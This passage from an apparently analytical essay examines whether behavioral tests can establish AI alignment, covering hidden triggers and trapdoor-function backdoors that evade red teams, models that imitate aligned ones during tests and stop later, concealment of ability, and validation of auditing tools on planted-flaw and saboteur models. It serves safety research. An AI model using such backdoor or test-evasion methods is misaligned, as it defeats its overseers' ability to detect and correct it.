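Le Cam's deficiency gives a similar figure. Compare the suite with a hypothetical experiment in which the developer watches the model in deployment and can tell the two models apart almost surely. The suite separates them by at most 0.095. By the two-state lower bound, it therefore falls short of the hypothetical experiment by at least

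½ (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.45.

This example applies the general theorem to invented numbers and does not measure a real suite. The exact deficiency is a little larger if a single trigger always exposes the unsafe model, as Srivastava assumes. Let q be the probability that the tests contain no trigger. Someone imitating the deployment evidence should call every exposed model unsafe, and call a model with a clean record unsafe with probability y. The error is then y for the safe model and q(1 − y) for the unsafe one. The deficiency is q/(1 + q), the value of y at which these errors are equal.

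| Test inputs, at one trigger in a million | Chance of at least one trigger | Lower bound on the shortfall | Exact shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |

The table shows that this kind of argument establishes less than the claim that no finite record is sufficient. Any fixed number of tests can miss a sufficiently rare trigger, but some finite number is enough to find any given trigger that occurs in the test inputs, however rarely. If testers could show that every dangerous trigger makes up at least one in a million of their inputs, they would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of hitting a given one. But this is difficult to show. If the test inputs contain no triggers, ε is zero and the shortfall stays at 0.5 however many tests are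 run.

### Testers who choose their questions

Real testers don't only draw inputs at random. Red teams, whose job is to provoke bad behavior, follow up on suspicious answers and try inputs that no standard test set contains. Srivastava therefore also considers an *adaptive* tester, who can choose any input in light of all the earlier answers. The corresponding bound is

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

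The proof uses a random function to mark each possible input as a trigger with probability ε, so that the answers to earlier questions give no information about whether the next input is a trigger. Each question then has probability ε of hitting a trigger, and the probability that at least one of m questions hits one is at most mε. If none does, the answers are the same as a safe model's.

This bound is far smaller than the passive one because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. If one input in a million is a trigger and the tester asks 100,000 questions, it is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.23 for Srivastava's passive bound. Randomly chosen triggers are rare everywhere, including in deployment, so the unsafe model causes hardly more harm on average than the safe one, and the tester's error is therefore small. The result could still matter if a single failure were catastrophic,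 but it does not show that a skilled red team can miss a danger that is common in deployment.

Triggers can be common in deployment and still escape a skilled tester only if something in deployment can produce them and the tester cannot. Srivastava arranges this with a *trapdoor one-way function* f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts, x and y, and the model misbehaves when f(y) = x. Someone in the deployment environment who holds the trapdoor can find a matching y for every x, so every deployment input can be a trigger. A tester who picks both parts at random finds a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ per attempt, where n is the length of x in bits. No tester with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better.

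The argument also requires that testers cannot compute f. Otherwise they could choose any y and use f(y) as x. Srivastava acknowledges that the separation between testing and deployment would then disappear.

If testers can't compute f, a long random password would be simpler than this construction and work just as well against someone who sees only inputs and outputs. The model would misbehave whenever it saw the password, and only the deployment environment would supply it. A digital signature would remove the restriction on testers, because knowing how to check a signature does not help anyone forge one.

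The cryptographic assumption therefore adds a case in which even the most ingenious behavioral testing fails while harm in deployment is universal, but this case requires an accomplice who knows the secret. It fits an attacker who tampers with a model's training and later activates the harmful behavior. It is less relevant to a model that becomes misaligned by accident, because that model would have to find for itself some feature of deployment that testers cannot reproduce.

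### Imitating a less perceptive model

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a related conclusion from the limits of the evaluator. Every agent treats some inputs as the same because it cannot tell them apart. Let P_A(s) be what an evaluator A perceives when it sees input s, and P_B(s) what the model B perceives. Suppose that B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can, and perhaps more. Then there is a function h that turns B's perception into A's by discarding the extra distinctions:

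P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)).

If an agent's replies depend only on what A perceives, its reply to s is R(P_A(s)) for some rule R. Model B can give exactly the same replies by following the rule R(h(P_B(s))). This result, Mahran's *emulation theorem*, means that a model that perceives more than its evaluator can pass for one that perceives only what the evaluator does.

A model that cannot distinguish two inputs must treat them alike, so it will fail on at least one of them if no single reply is acceptable for both. Tests can therefore show that a model distinguishes two inputs, but not that it cannot, because a model that is able to distinguish them can still treat them alike.

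Mahran illustrates this with a judge who reads only the final digit of a worked solution. One model also detects whether the reasoning is valid, while another detects only the digit. If both reply with a valid solution ending in the same digit, no one can distinguish them by their replies. A model that misreads 8 as 3 fails without concealing anything. A detector that treated failure as a sign of concealment would flag this model and miss the one that was concealing its ability.

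A better judge would not necessarily help. A judge who also checked the reasoning would reject some of the concealing model's replies, but would reject the same replies from the model that really can't follow the reasoning. More generally, when one model imitates another exactly, no evaluator who sees only behavior can tell them apart.

Mahran's theorem concerns what a model can tell apart, not its values or competence. It applies to models that always give the same reply to the same input and retain nothing between tests. It shows that a suitable rule for replying exists, but not that a model could work it out, know enough about its target to follow it, or be inclined to do so. Inexact imitation, which is probably what a real model would manage, remains an open problem in this theory.

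The emulation theorem has another limit when applied to misalignment. A misaligned model that imitated an aligned one exactly in every situation, including deployment, would have the same latent disposition and do no more harm, whatever its internal goals. The danger comes from a model that imitates an aligned one during tests and stops later. The two would be another divergent pair, and the theorem does not show that training is likely to produce one.

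### Whether the argument condemns all induction

One objection is that this problem is not specific to AI. Finite evidence never logically settles what happens in unobserved cases, so rejecting behavioral tests for this reason would mean rejecting drug trials and crash tests too. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the theorem is a form of *underdetermination*, the long-recognized problem that several theories can fit the same observations. On this account, AI testing differs because the test can influence the behavior it measures, so more data of the same kind may not bring the tester closer to the answer.

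*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a different puzzle, which the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and always correctly, their answers fit both ordinary addition and "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in those answers shows which operation the person meant by "plus".

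Barman and colleagues distinguish Kripke's puzzle from David Hume's general doubt about induction, because the puzzle is about what fixes the meaning of a word. One reply to the puzzle is that the person is disposed to add, but a skeptic can ask how anyone knows that the person is not disposed to follow quus instead. Another reply is that a learner may have a built-in bias toward the right rule. Barman and colleagues respond that even if a network can represent every computable rule, this does not show that it can learn new ones from examples.

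Kripke's puzzle is weaker for a model with fixed weights than for a speaker. The weights and the procedure for choosing outputs together determine the probability of every reply to every input. There is therefore a fact about what the model would do on untested inputs, though the developer doesn't know it.

The puzzle has a counterpart in practice, since some networks do follow a rule only within a limited range. Barman and colleagues tested networks on sums with more digits than those in their training data. The networks were almost always right on sums of familiar length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers also examined six methods of improving generalization. Many of these helped, some considerably, but they did not eliminate the collapse. The networks' errors were failures of ability, however, and the researchers found them through further behavioral tests.

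The objection works against anyone who concludes that tests are worthless because they can't identify a model's disposition. Developers don't need to exclude every possible disposition, just as scientists rarely need to exclude every rival theory. The objection is weaker against the claims about decision and prediction, because a clean record can fail the ordinary standards of evidence that separate good inductive arguments from bad ones.

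*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers one such standard. Following the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo, it treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Roughly, a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. In the example with one trigger in a million, an unsafe model would pass 100,000 tests about 90% of the time, so passing them is weak evidence of safety. It would pass three million tests only 5% of the time, so together those tests are severe. If no test contains a trigger, the unsafe model always passes, and no number of tests is severe. The standard accepts some records, so it does not rule out induction in general.

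The same point has a Bayesian form. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model is misaligned, and that some misaligned models always behave perfectly in its tests. A clean record cannot lower the probability of such a model below its starting value. At best, the tests exclude every other misaligned model. In that case, if the probability of an undetectable misaligned model started at 0.5%, it is 0.005/0.905, or 0.55%, after a clean record. If it started at 2%, it is 2.2%. A developer who loses 100 units by deploying a misaligned model and 1 by withholding an aligned one should deploy only if the probability of misalignment is below about 1%. It should therefore deploy in the 0.5% case and withhold in the 2% case, even though its tests and results are identical in both.

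Drug trials face the same limit in principle. A drug that worked only during trials would pass every one of them. Researchers can ignore this possibility because they know enough about chemistry to give it a negligible probability before any trial begins. A developer who wants to rely on a clean record needs comparable grounds for thinking that a model is very unlikely to behave well in its tests and badly elsewhere.

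## The case that finite testing suffices for a restricted class of models

Moore's theorem depends on a second machine that matches the first throughout the experiment and differs afterward. Defenders of behavioral testing reply that testers need not consider every conceivable machine, and that with fewer candidates a finite record can be enough. Engineers who test hardware and software already work this way. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) address the same difficulty by choosing a *fault domain*, the class of machines that the product under test might be. A test suite is *complete* for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the tests also behaves correctly on every other input sequence.

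Restricting the candidate rules can let a few tests settle the answers to some untested inputs but not others. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, study unknown rules that are weighted sums in modular arithmetic. Suppose such a rule takes three inputs, works modulo 7, and gives 2 for (1, 0, 0) and 3 for (0, 1, 0). It must then give 5 for the untested input (1, 1, 0), but its answer to (0, 0, 1) could be any number from 0 to 6. Someone who did not know that the rule was a weighted sum could conclude nothing about either input. For these rules, the tests determine the answer to a new input exactly when that input is a weighted sum of the tested ones.

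### Complete suites for small machines

Vaandrager and Melse use the example of a turnstile with two internal states, locked and unlocked. It accepts two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks the turnstile but produces no response. A push gets the response "locked" if the turnstile is locked and "free" if it is unlocked. Suppose also that the turnstile locks again once someone has passed. A tester has this specification and wants to know whether a real turnstile, whose workings are hidden, follows it.

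The *W-method*, which Vasilevskii and Chow discovered independently, builds a complete suite from two sets of input sequences, as Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*:

- A *state cover* C reaches every internal state of the specification. For the turnstile, it contains the empty sequence and a single coin.
- A *characterization set* W tells the states apart by their responses. Here, one push is enough.

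Each test is a sequence from C, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, followed by a sequence from W. If the real machine has at most k more states than the specification and passes all these tests, the two are equivalent.

With k = 0, the turnstile needs only three tests, each starting from a reset machine. They are listed here with the correct responses to the pushes in parentheses: push, push ("locked, locked"); coin, coin, push ("free"); and coin, push, push ("free, locked"). If the real turnstile gives these responses, it must have one state that responds to a push with "locked" and another that responds with "free". If it has no other states, the final push in each test shows which state the machine was in just before it. The first test shows that pushing a locked turnstile leaves it locked, the second that adding a coin to an unlocked one leaves it unlocked, and the third that pushing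 through an unlocked one locks it. The tester now knows every transition and can predict the responses to an input sequence of any length.

The conclusion depends on the limit of two states. A faulty turnstile that unlocks itself after two pushes, and so lets people through free on the third, has three states and passes all three tests. The suite for k = 1 has six tests, one of which is three pushes in a row, and it catches the fault. In general, the turnstile needs 3 × 2ᵏ tests, leaving out any that are merely the beginning of a longer one:

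| Most states the real turnstile may have | Extra states k | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 | 3,072 |
| 22 | 20 | 3.1 million |
| 32 | 30 | 3.2 billion |

The number of tests grows faster when there are more possible inputs. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) shows that it is at most proportional to n² × mᵏ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification, m the number of inputs, and k the number of extra states. If the inputs were the 100,000 tokens of a language model's vocabulary, each extra state could multiply the number of tests by 100,000.

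Vaandrager and Melse point out that testers usually have no sensible way to keep k small, because each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. Ten such variables could give the turnstile 2,048 states, and the number of tests for that bound has more than 600 digits. They therefore limit how hard the states are to reach instead of how many there are, and prove that the W-method's suite is also complete for machines in which every state is within k inputs of one that the state cover reaches. With k = 10, the turnstile's 3,072 tests cover machines with up to 3,071 states instead of 12.

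This is a much more plausible assumption for ordinary bugs, which engineers do not hide on purpose. It still excludes a turnstile that opens after a secret sequence of 20 coins and pushes. Moore had already used combination locks as an example of machines that are hard to test.

### Whether a language model has few enough states

A language model has a bounded number of states, but the bound is far too large to use. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens (the longest text it can read at once) is equivalent to a random process with about Tᴷ states. For GPT-3, the table of possible transitions between states has about 10⁹⁶³² entries.

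A coarser description has far fewer states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) used records of language-model agents at work, keeping only the type of each step, such as a search or an edit. Finite-state machines with 7 to 43 states could replay new records almost perfectly. These machines are small because the method creates one state for each type of step, plus a starting state, and the list of types is short. Cho and colleagues say that they recover the pattern in the observed records, and that such examples alone are not enough to identify the machine that generated them.

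These machines may also omit what matters for alignment. On one benchmark, a single machine perfectly replayed the records of four different language models, so we cannot tell the four apart from its structure. An agent that edits a file to sabotage it could produce the same symbol as one that edits it honestly.

The W-method has two further requirements that language models do not meet. It runs each test once, so it needs a machine that always responds the same way to the same input. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that about 5.5% of runs failed even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. It also found that testing each prompt only a few times underestimated the risk. Kocsis and colleagues extend the method to machines with several possible transitions for the same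 input and to machines whose transitions carry whole-number weights. But if a machine's responses are random, no finite number of runs establishes their exact probabilities. The method also needs a specification that gives the correct response to every input sequence, and nobody has written one for an aligned language model.

Someone who thinks finite records are insufficient can therefore accept the W-method's guarantee but deny that testers can have the upper bound it requires on the model's number of states. Testers must know this bound before testing begins, because any finite test can miss extra states added by Moore's counter.

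### What a clean sample guarantees

Random sampling can support a prediction without any limit on what the model might be, but it requires assuming that the model's inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests.

Let p be the unknown rate at which the model fails on inputs from this distribution. If a tester draws n inputs independently, all n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this probability is down to 5%:

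(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no complications from an operation, and said it applies when n is above 30. By the rule, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 operations without a complication.

To show that a model fails at most once in a million inputs, the tester needs

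n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001), or 2,995,731 clean trials.

A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials for the same limit, and a plan that allows none but requires 99% confidence needs 4.6 million. The largest of the eight safety suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a run with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate, or about one in 700.

This guarantee directly addresses the theorems about divergent models. A model with a hidden trigger is likely to pass the tests only if the trigger is rare among the test inputs, and by assumption the trigger is then equally rare in deployment. Passing the tests therefore gives the developer a bound on how often the model will fail, which may be enough for the decision even though the developer still doesn't know whether a trigger exists.

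The bound may still not be low enough. A failure rate of one in a million could mean a thousand harmful answers a day for a service that handles a billion daily requests. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs a much lower rate, and the number of trials required rises in inverse proportion to it.

Aviation engineers have faced this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an expected 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They conclude that black-box testing of software cannot establish such low failure rates in practice.

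Short prompts are much quicker to test than flights, but long tasks for AI agents are not. If each trial takes ten hours, 10,000 copies of an agent need about four months to run three million trials.

Knowing how a program works can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test it. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give an example in which one step of automated reasoning about a program's code proves it correct on 99.4% of its inputs. Testers then need to sample only the rest, where each trial is 176 times as informative. Their tool works on programs whose branches depend on simple integer arithmetic, and nobody can divide a language model's inputs this way by observing its behavior.

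The prompts may also not be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one well probably handles the others well. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, three million prompts count as about 880,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 in a million to about 3.4 in a million. Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation, but developers can estimate the correlation from their own results.

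Tests also have to count individual harmful responses, because those are what users receive. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. This result can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, because the report does not give the number of harmful responses.

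### When deployment differs from the tests

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that tests match deployment, which is doubtful for current safety benchmarks. Kaur compared the prompts in two of them with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of wording similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks could still resemble hostile users' requests, of which Kaur found no large public collection.

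A weaker assumption can preserve part of the guarantee. Let R be the largest ratio between how common any set of inputs is in deployment and how common it is in the tests. The failure rate in deployment is then at most R times the rate in the tests, so n clean trials bound the deployment rate at about 3R/n. For example, suppose long tasks make up 10% of the tests and 50% of deployment, and the inputs are otherwise alike. Then R is 5, and three million clean trials bound the deployment failure rate at about five in a million.

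In Srivastava's example, one test input in a million contains the trigger, so R is a million, and even after three million clean trials the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 100%. If deployment contains inputs that the tests could never produce, R is infinite and the tests give no bound.

When tests find failures, testers can correct the estimated failure rate for differences between the test cases and the cases the model will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting the results by how often each class should occur in use. If a model fails on 0.1% of short requests and 2% of long tasks, its failure rate is 0.29% in tests where a tenth of the cases are long tasks, and 1.05% in a deployment where half are.

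This correction assumes that the classes capture every relevant difference. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when they do not, for instance because the two groups of texts have different kinds of authors. They prove that the error from such omitted variables is at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

Testers can use data to estimate σ, which measures how poorly the observed features predict the model's errors, and ν, which measures how unevenly the tests cover the new distribution. The other three factors describe how strongly the omitted variables affect the errors and the shift, and how closely those effects are related. Testers cannot identify these factors from the data, so Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with observed variables.

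Developers can check parts of this assumption for a language model, such as whether test prompts match real requests in topic and length, but they cannot list every feature that might affect the model's behavior. Those who think finite testing is insufficient will argue that the unlisted features are the dangerous ones, because a model that is misaligned only in deployment must be responding to something the tests lack.

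### Agents that act on a world model

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) allow deployment to differ from the tests but restrict how the AI makes decisions. They assume an agent acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of beliefs about causes and effects, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to those beliefs. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each decision in the environment where observers watched it. The observers know these probabilities and can measure the utility, but cannot see the world model. They want to predict the agent's choice after a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z.

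In cases that already had the value z, the world model has to agree with the observed results. In all other cases, it could predict anything. Suppose that utility is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. After the change, the agent's expected utility from decision d is at least P_d(z, good), the probability under d that a case already had the value z and ended well. The expected utility from another decision e is at most 1 − P_e(z, bad), because every case might end well except those that had the value z and ended badly. The agent's preference for d over e, which is the difference between the two expected utilities, is therefore at least

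P_d(z, good) + P_e(z, bad) − 1.

If this number is positive, the agent will not choose e.

Bellot and colleagues apply the bound to a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Suppose the AI then treats people who all have this reading because they take a second drug. The preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least 0.40 + 0.20 − 1 = −0.40, and the preference for 0 over 1 is at least 0.20 + 0 − 1 = −0.80. Neither number is positive, so the AI might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

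The prediction would be possible if the reading had been common enough in training. If 90% of patients had it, and treatment 1 worked for 90% of them and treatment 0 for 30%, the preference for treatment 1 would be at least 0.81 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.44. Neither of the formula's first two terms can exceed the share of cases that already had the value z, so if the agent's decisions do not affect Z, that share must be more than half before observers can exclude any decision. For example, if the change gives an agent access to real payments, most of the observed cases must already have included such access.

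These bounds are tight, meaning that for any decision they don't exclude, some world model fits all the observations and makes that decision optimal. Watching the agent in several environments gives narrower bounds, which are also tight. At the extreme, if observers watched it in an environment where Z is already fixed at z, they would know its preference exactly, but the change would no longer be new.

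If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but nobody specifies how, the bounds on its preference run from −1 to 1 and rule nothing out, whatever the observers saw before. Telling the agent how common each reading is in the new environment makes some inference possible again, although Bellot and colleagues' bounds for this case are not tight. If 90% of the new patients have the reading, the lower limits are −0.55 for preferring treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for preferring treatment 0 over treatment 1.

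Developers can partly check whether a language model is grounded by comparing the results it predicts for its actions with the actual results, though the model might not act on the beliefs it reports. Small errors in those beliefs have a limited effect. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limits in the original example dropped from −0.40 to −0.55 and from −0.80 to −0.88.

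The main results depend on the assumption that the agent wants what the observers measure. This assumption about utility is harder to defend when the question is whether a model is misaligned, because a misaligned agent may want something else. Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider an agent with a proxy goal. In their example, whenever the measured result is good, the agent also regards it as good with probability at least α. If α is 0.9, the preference for treatment 1 is at least 0.9 × 0.40 − 1 = −0.64. If α is zero, the lower bound is −1 and observers can infer nothing about the preference from behavior.

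This version of the bound, α × P_d(z, good) − 1, can never be positive, so it cannot exclude any decision however close α is to 1. The reason is that it allows the agent to like every result that the observers consider bad. Excluding a decision requires a second assumption, that the agent regards a bad result as good with probability at most some β. The lower limit then becomes

α × P_d(z, good) + (1 − β) × P_e(z, bad) − 1.

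In the example where 90% of patients had the reading, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 give a limit of 0.30, which is enough to predict that the AI will choose treatment 1. But observers cannot measure α or β, because they see only the results and not how the agent values them. Someone who thinks finite testing is insufficient can reply that assuming values for α and β means assuming how far the agent's goals match the intended ones, which is what the developer wanted the tests to reveal.

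## Whether the error rates of evaluations can be measured

Ranking two suites requires the probability of each result in each state. The rates of suites A, B and C are invented, so a developer who wants to rank real suites has to estimate theirs. Measuring them directly would mean running each suite on many models known to be misaligned and many known to be aligned, and counting the flags, but nobody has such a sample. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the ground truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown and that confounding variables are hard to control. Researchers therefore build models with flaws they have chosen, and they disagree about whether error rates measured on these models hold for naturally occurring flaws.

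### Models with planted flaws

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden flaw. They can train it on conversations that demonstrate the flaw or documents that describe it, or give it secret instructions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 organisms with 14 behaviors between them, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the organisms not to confess when asked.

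The share of organisms that a suite flags estimates its detection rate, and the share of ordinary models it flags estimates its false-alarm rate. Both estimates need correct labels, and ordinary models can't be assumed to be aligned. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of sabotage, found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated deployments. It attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning too much role-playing and goal-seeking. Whether a flag on such a model is a false alarm depends on whether overeagerness counts as misalignment.

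### How researchers validated Bloom and Petri

Anthropic's tool Bloom measures how often a model shows a behavior that the researcher describes. It generates scenarios meant to elicit the behavior, plays them out with the model under test, and uses another model to score each transcript from 1 to 10. To validate the tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) wrote system prompts that each told Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten quirks. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions. The models that ran and scored the conversations could not see the instructions. For nine of the ten quirks, a clearly larger share of the instructed model's conversations scored 7 or higher.

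The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the organism did. Bloom's result was arguably correct, and the label "clean" was wrong for that trait.

If nine out of ten is treated as a detection rate, its 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to almost 100%. There is no matching false-alarm rate, because the test compared each organism with a version without the flaw, which a developer with a new model does not have. The result also depends on which model runs the conversations. For a quirk that makes the organism increasingly peppy, the gap between organism and baseline was only one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about six points when other models did.

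Petri, also from Anthropic, searches more broadly. An auditor model generates scenarios and simulates the users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts on dozens of dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests look more realistic. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to the error rates of Petri or similar tools.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tested Petri 2.0 and their own tool, SimpleAudit, on safe models and "abliterated" copies, which had been edited to remove their refusal behavior. They report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random run of an abliterated copy scores worse than a random run of its safe counterpart. It was between 0.89 and 1.00 for SimpleAudit and above 0.99 for one Petri dimension, "concerning". The team was testing whether at least one of Petri's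 38 dimensions would work as a safety score, and some of the others did not. They also switched off Petri's measures against evaluation awareness. A model that has lost its refusals is easy to detect because it does not try to hide the change.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran an investigator agent 16 times on each model organism in AuditBench. The agent could chat with the organism and then had to make ten guesses at its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. When the agent could also read transcripts from an earlier version of Petri, using its default scenarios, the figure was 30.9%. These runs measure detection but not false alarms, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior and the agent would have made ten guesses even about a model without one.

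Only the third study counts both kinds of error for whole models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent. The person and agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, which were not trained to conceal it, and flagged neither of two benign models.

| Validation | Flawed models | Clean models | Detection | False alarms |
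|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Bloom | 10, by instruction | Uninstructed twins | 9 of 10 (55–100%) | Not measured |
| Gautam and colleagues, Petri 2.0 | 3, refusals removed | 3 safe twins | Area above 0.99 | Included in the area |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with Petri | 56, by training | None | 30.9% of runs | Not measured |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person with agent | 3, by training | 2 | 3 of 3 (29–100%) | 0 of 2 (0–84%) |

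The ranges in parentheses are exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts. They assume the models were drawn at random from some population, which is generous because the researchers chose the models.

By Blackwell's theorem, an agent with chat access and Petri's transcripts should do at least as well as an agent with chat access alone, provided it makes the best use of the evidence. The agent in AuditBench did not. With the transcripts, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Runs that read Petri's summaries questioned the organism about a third as often, and half of these runs used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. The measured rates therefore depend on both the tool and its user, and a better investigator could reverse the ranking.

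### Testing dominance from data

With two states, one suite dominates another when its ROC curve is nowhere lower. To test this, researchers can run both suites on the same flawed and clean models and plot the estimated curves with confidence bands. If one suite's whole band lies above the other's, the data support dominance. If each suite's band lies entirely above the other's at some false-alarm rate, neither dominates. Otherwise the ranking is undecided. Because all ROC curves meet at the lower-left and upper-right corners of the graph, the bands always overlap there. Researchers can therefore show dominance only up to a small tolerance, which amounts to an upper limit on the deficiency.

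As an invented example, suppose researchers try suites A and C on 20 flawed and 20 clean models, and the counts happen to match the true rates exactly:

| Suite and models | Flagged | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flawed | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.36–0.81 |
| A, clean | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.01–0.32 |
| C, flawed | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.19–0.64 |
| C, clean | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.01–0.32 |

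A really does dominate C, but these data cannot show it. A's rates could be as poor as 0.36 and 0.32, and C's as good as 0.64 and 0.01, in which case C would dominate A. (A formal test needs even wider intervals, because all four must hold at once.)

Using the same models for both suites helps, because researchers can then look only at the models on which the suites disagree. In the best case for A, it flags every flawed model that C flags and four more. If the suites had equal detection rates, all four disagreements would still favor the same suite by chance one time in eight. With separate samples, researchers would need about 97 flawed models per suite for an 80% chance of showing that a detection rate of 0.60 is higher than one of 0.40.

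Low false-alarm rates are harder to establish. Suite B's main advantage over A is that it flags only 1% of clean models. If it flags none of 20 clean models, the 95% interval for that rate still reaches 17%. Lowering the upper end to 1% would take 368 clean models with no flags.

Suites that return a numerical score have a whole curve to estimate. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits how far an observed distribution of scores is likely to be from the true one. To cover the whole ROC curve with 95% confidence, the band must extend

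√(ln 80 / 2n)

in both the horizontal and vertical directions, where n is the number of flawed models and also the number of clean ones. This is 0.33 for 20 of each, 0.10 for 200 and 0.03 for 2,000. A's deficiency relative to B is only 0.041, and a band that narrow would require about 1,300 models of each kind.

These margins are wide enough to affect a release decision. At a 10% prior, a clean result from A lowers the probability of misalignment to 4.7% if its rates are exactly 0.60 and 0.10. If the rates can lie anywhere in the intervals estimated from 20 models of each kind, the probability could be between 2.1% and 9.4%. A developer who loses ten times as much from a bad deployment as from a needless delay should deploy only if the probability is below 9.1%, so the data don't quite show that a clean result is enough to justify deployment.

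### Why many prompts do not replace many models

Prompts are cheap and model organisms are expensive, so it is tempting to run thousands of prompts on a few organisms. This gives a precise estimate of how a suite performs on those organisms but says little about how it would perform on others. Suppose researchers run a suite n times on each of m flawed models. The variance of the estimated detection rate is

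σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (mn),

where σ_b² is the variance of the true detection rate between models and σ_w² is the average variance between runs on the same model. More runs shrink only the second term.

If ρ is the share of total variance that is between models, n runs on each of m models are equivalent to mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, by the same correction that Kaur applies to families of prompts. This number is at most m/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, 50 runs on each of 20 models are equivalent to about 39 independent runs, and a million runs on each are equivalent to about 40. At the same ρ, any number of runs on a single model is equivalent to at most two independent runs.

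Success rates can differ greatly between models. Using chat alone, the investigator in AuditBench succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on the animal-welfare organisms, but in only 1 of 16 on one organism that opposes AI regulation. AuditBench's 56 organisms are also less varied than their number suggests, because they combine 14 behaviors with four training recipes and all start from the same base model. Gautam and colleagues' perfect or nearly perfect scores come from ten runs on each member of three pairs of models, so they show that the tools can repeatedly tell apart the two models in each of those pairs.

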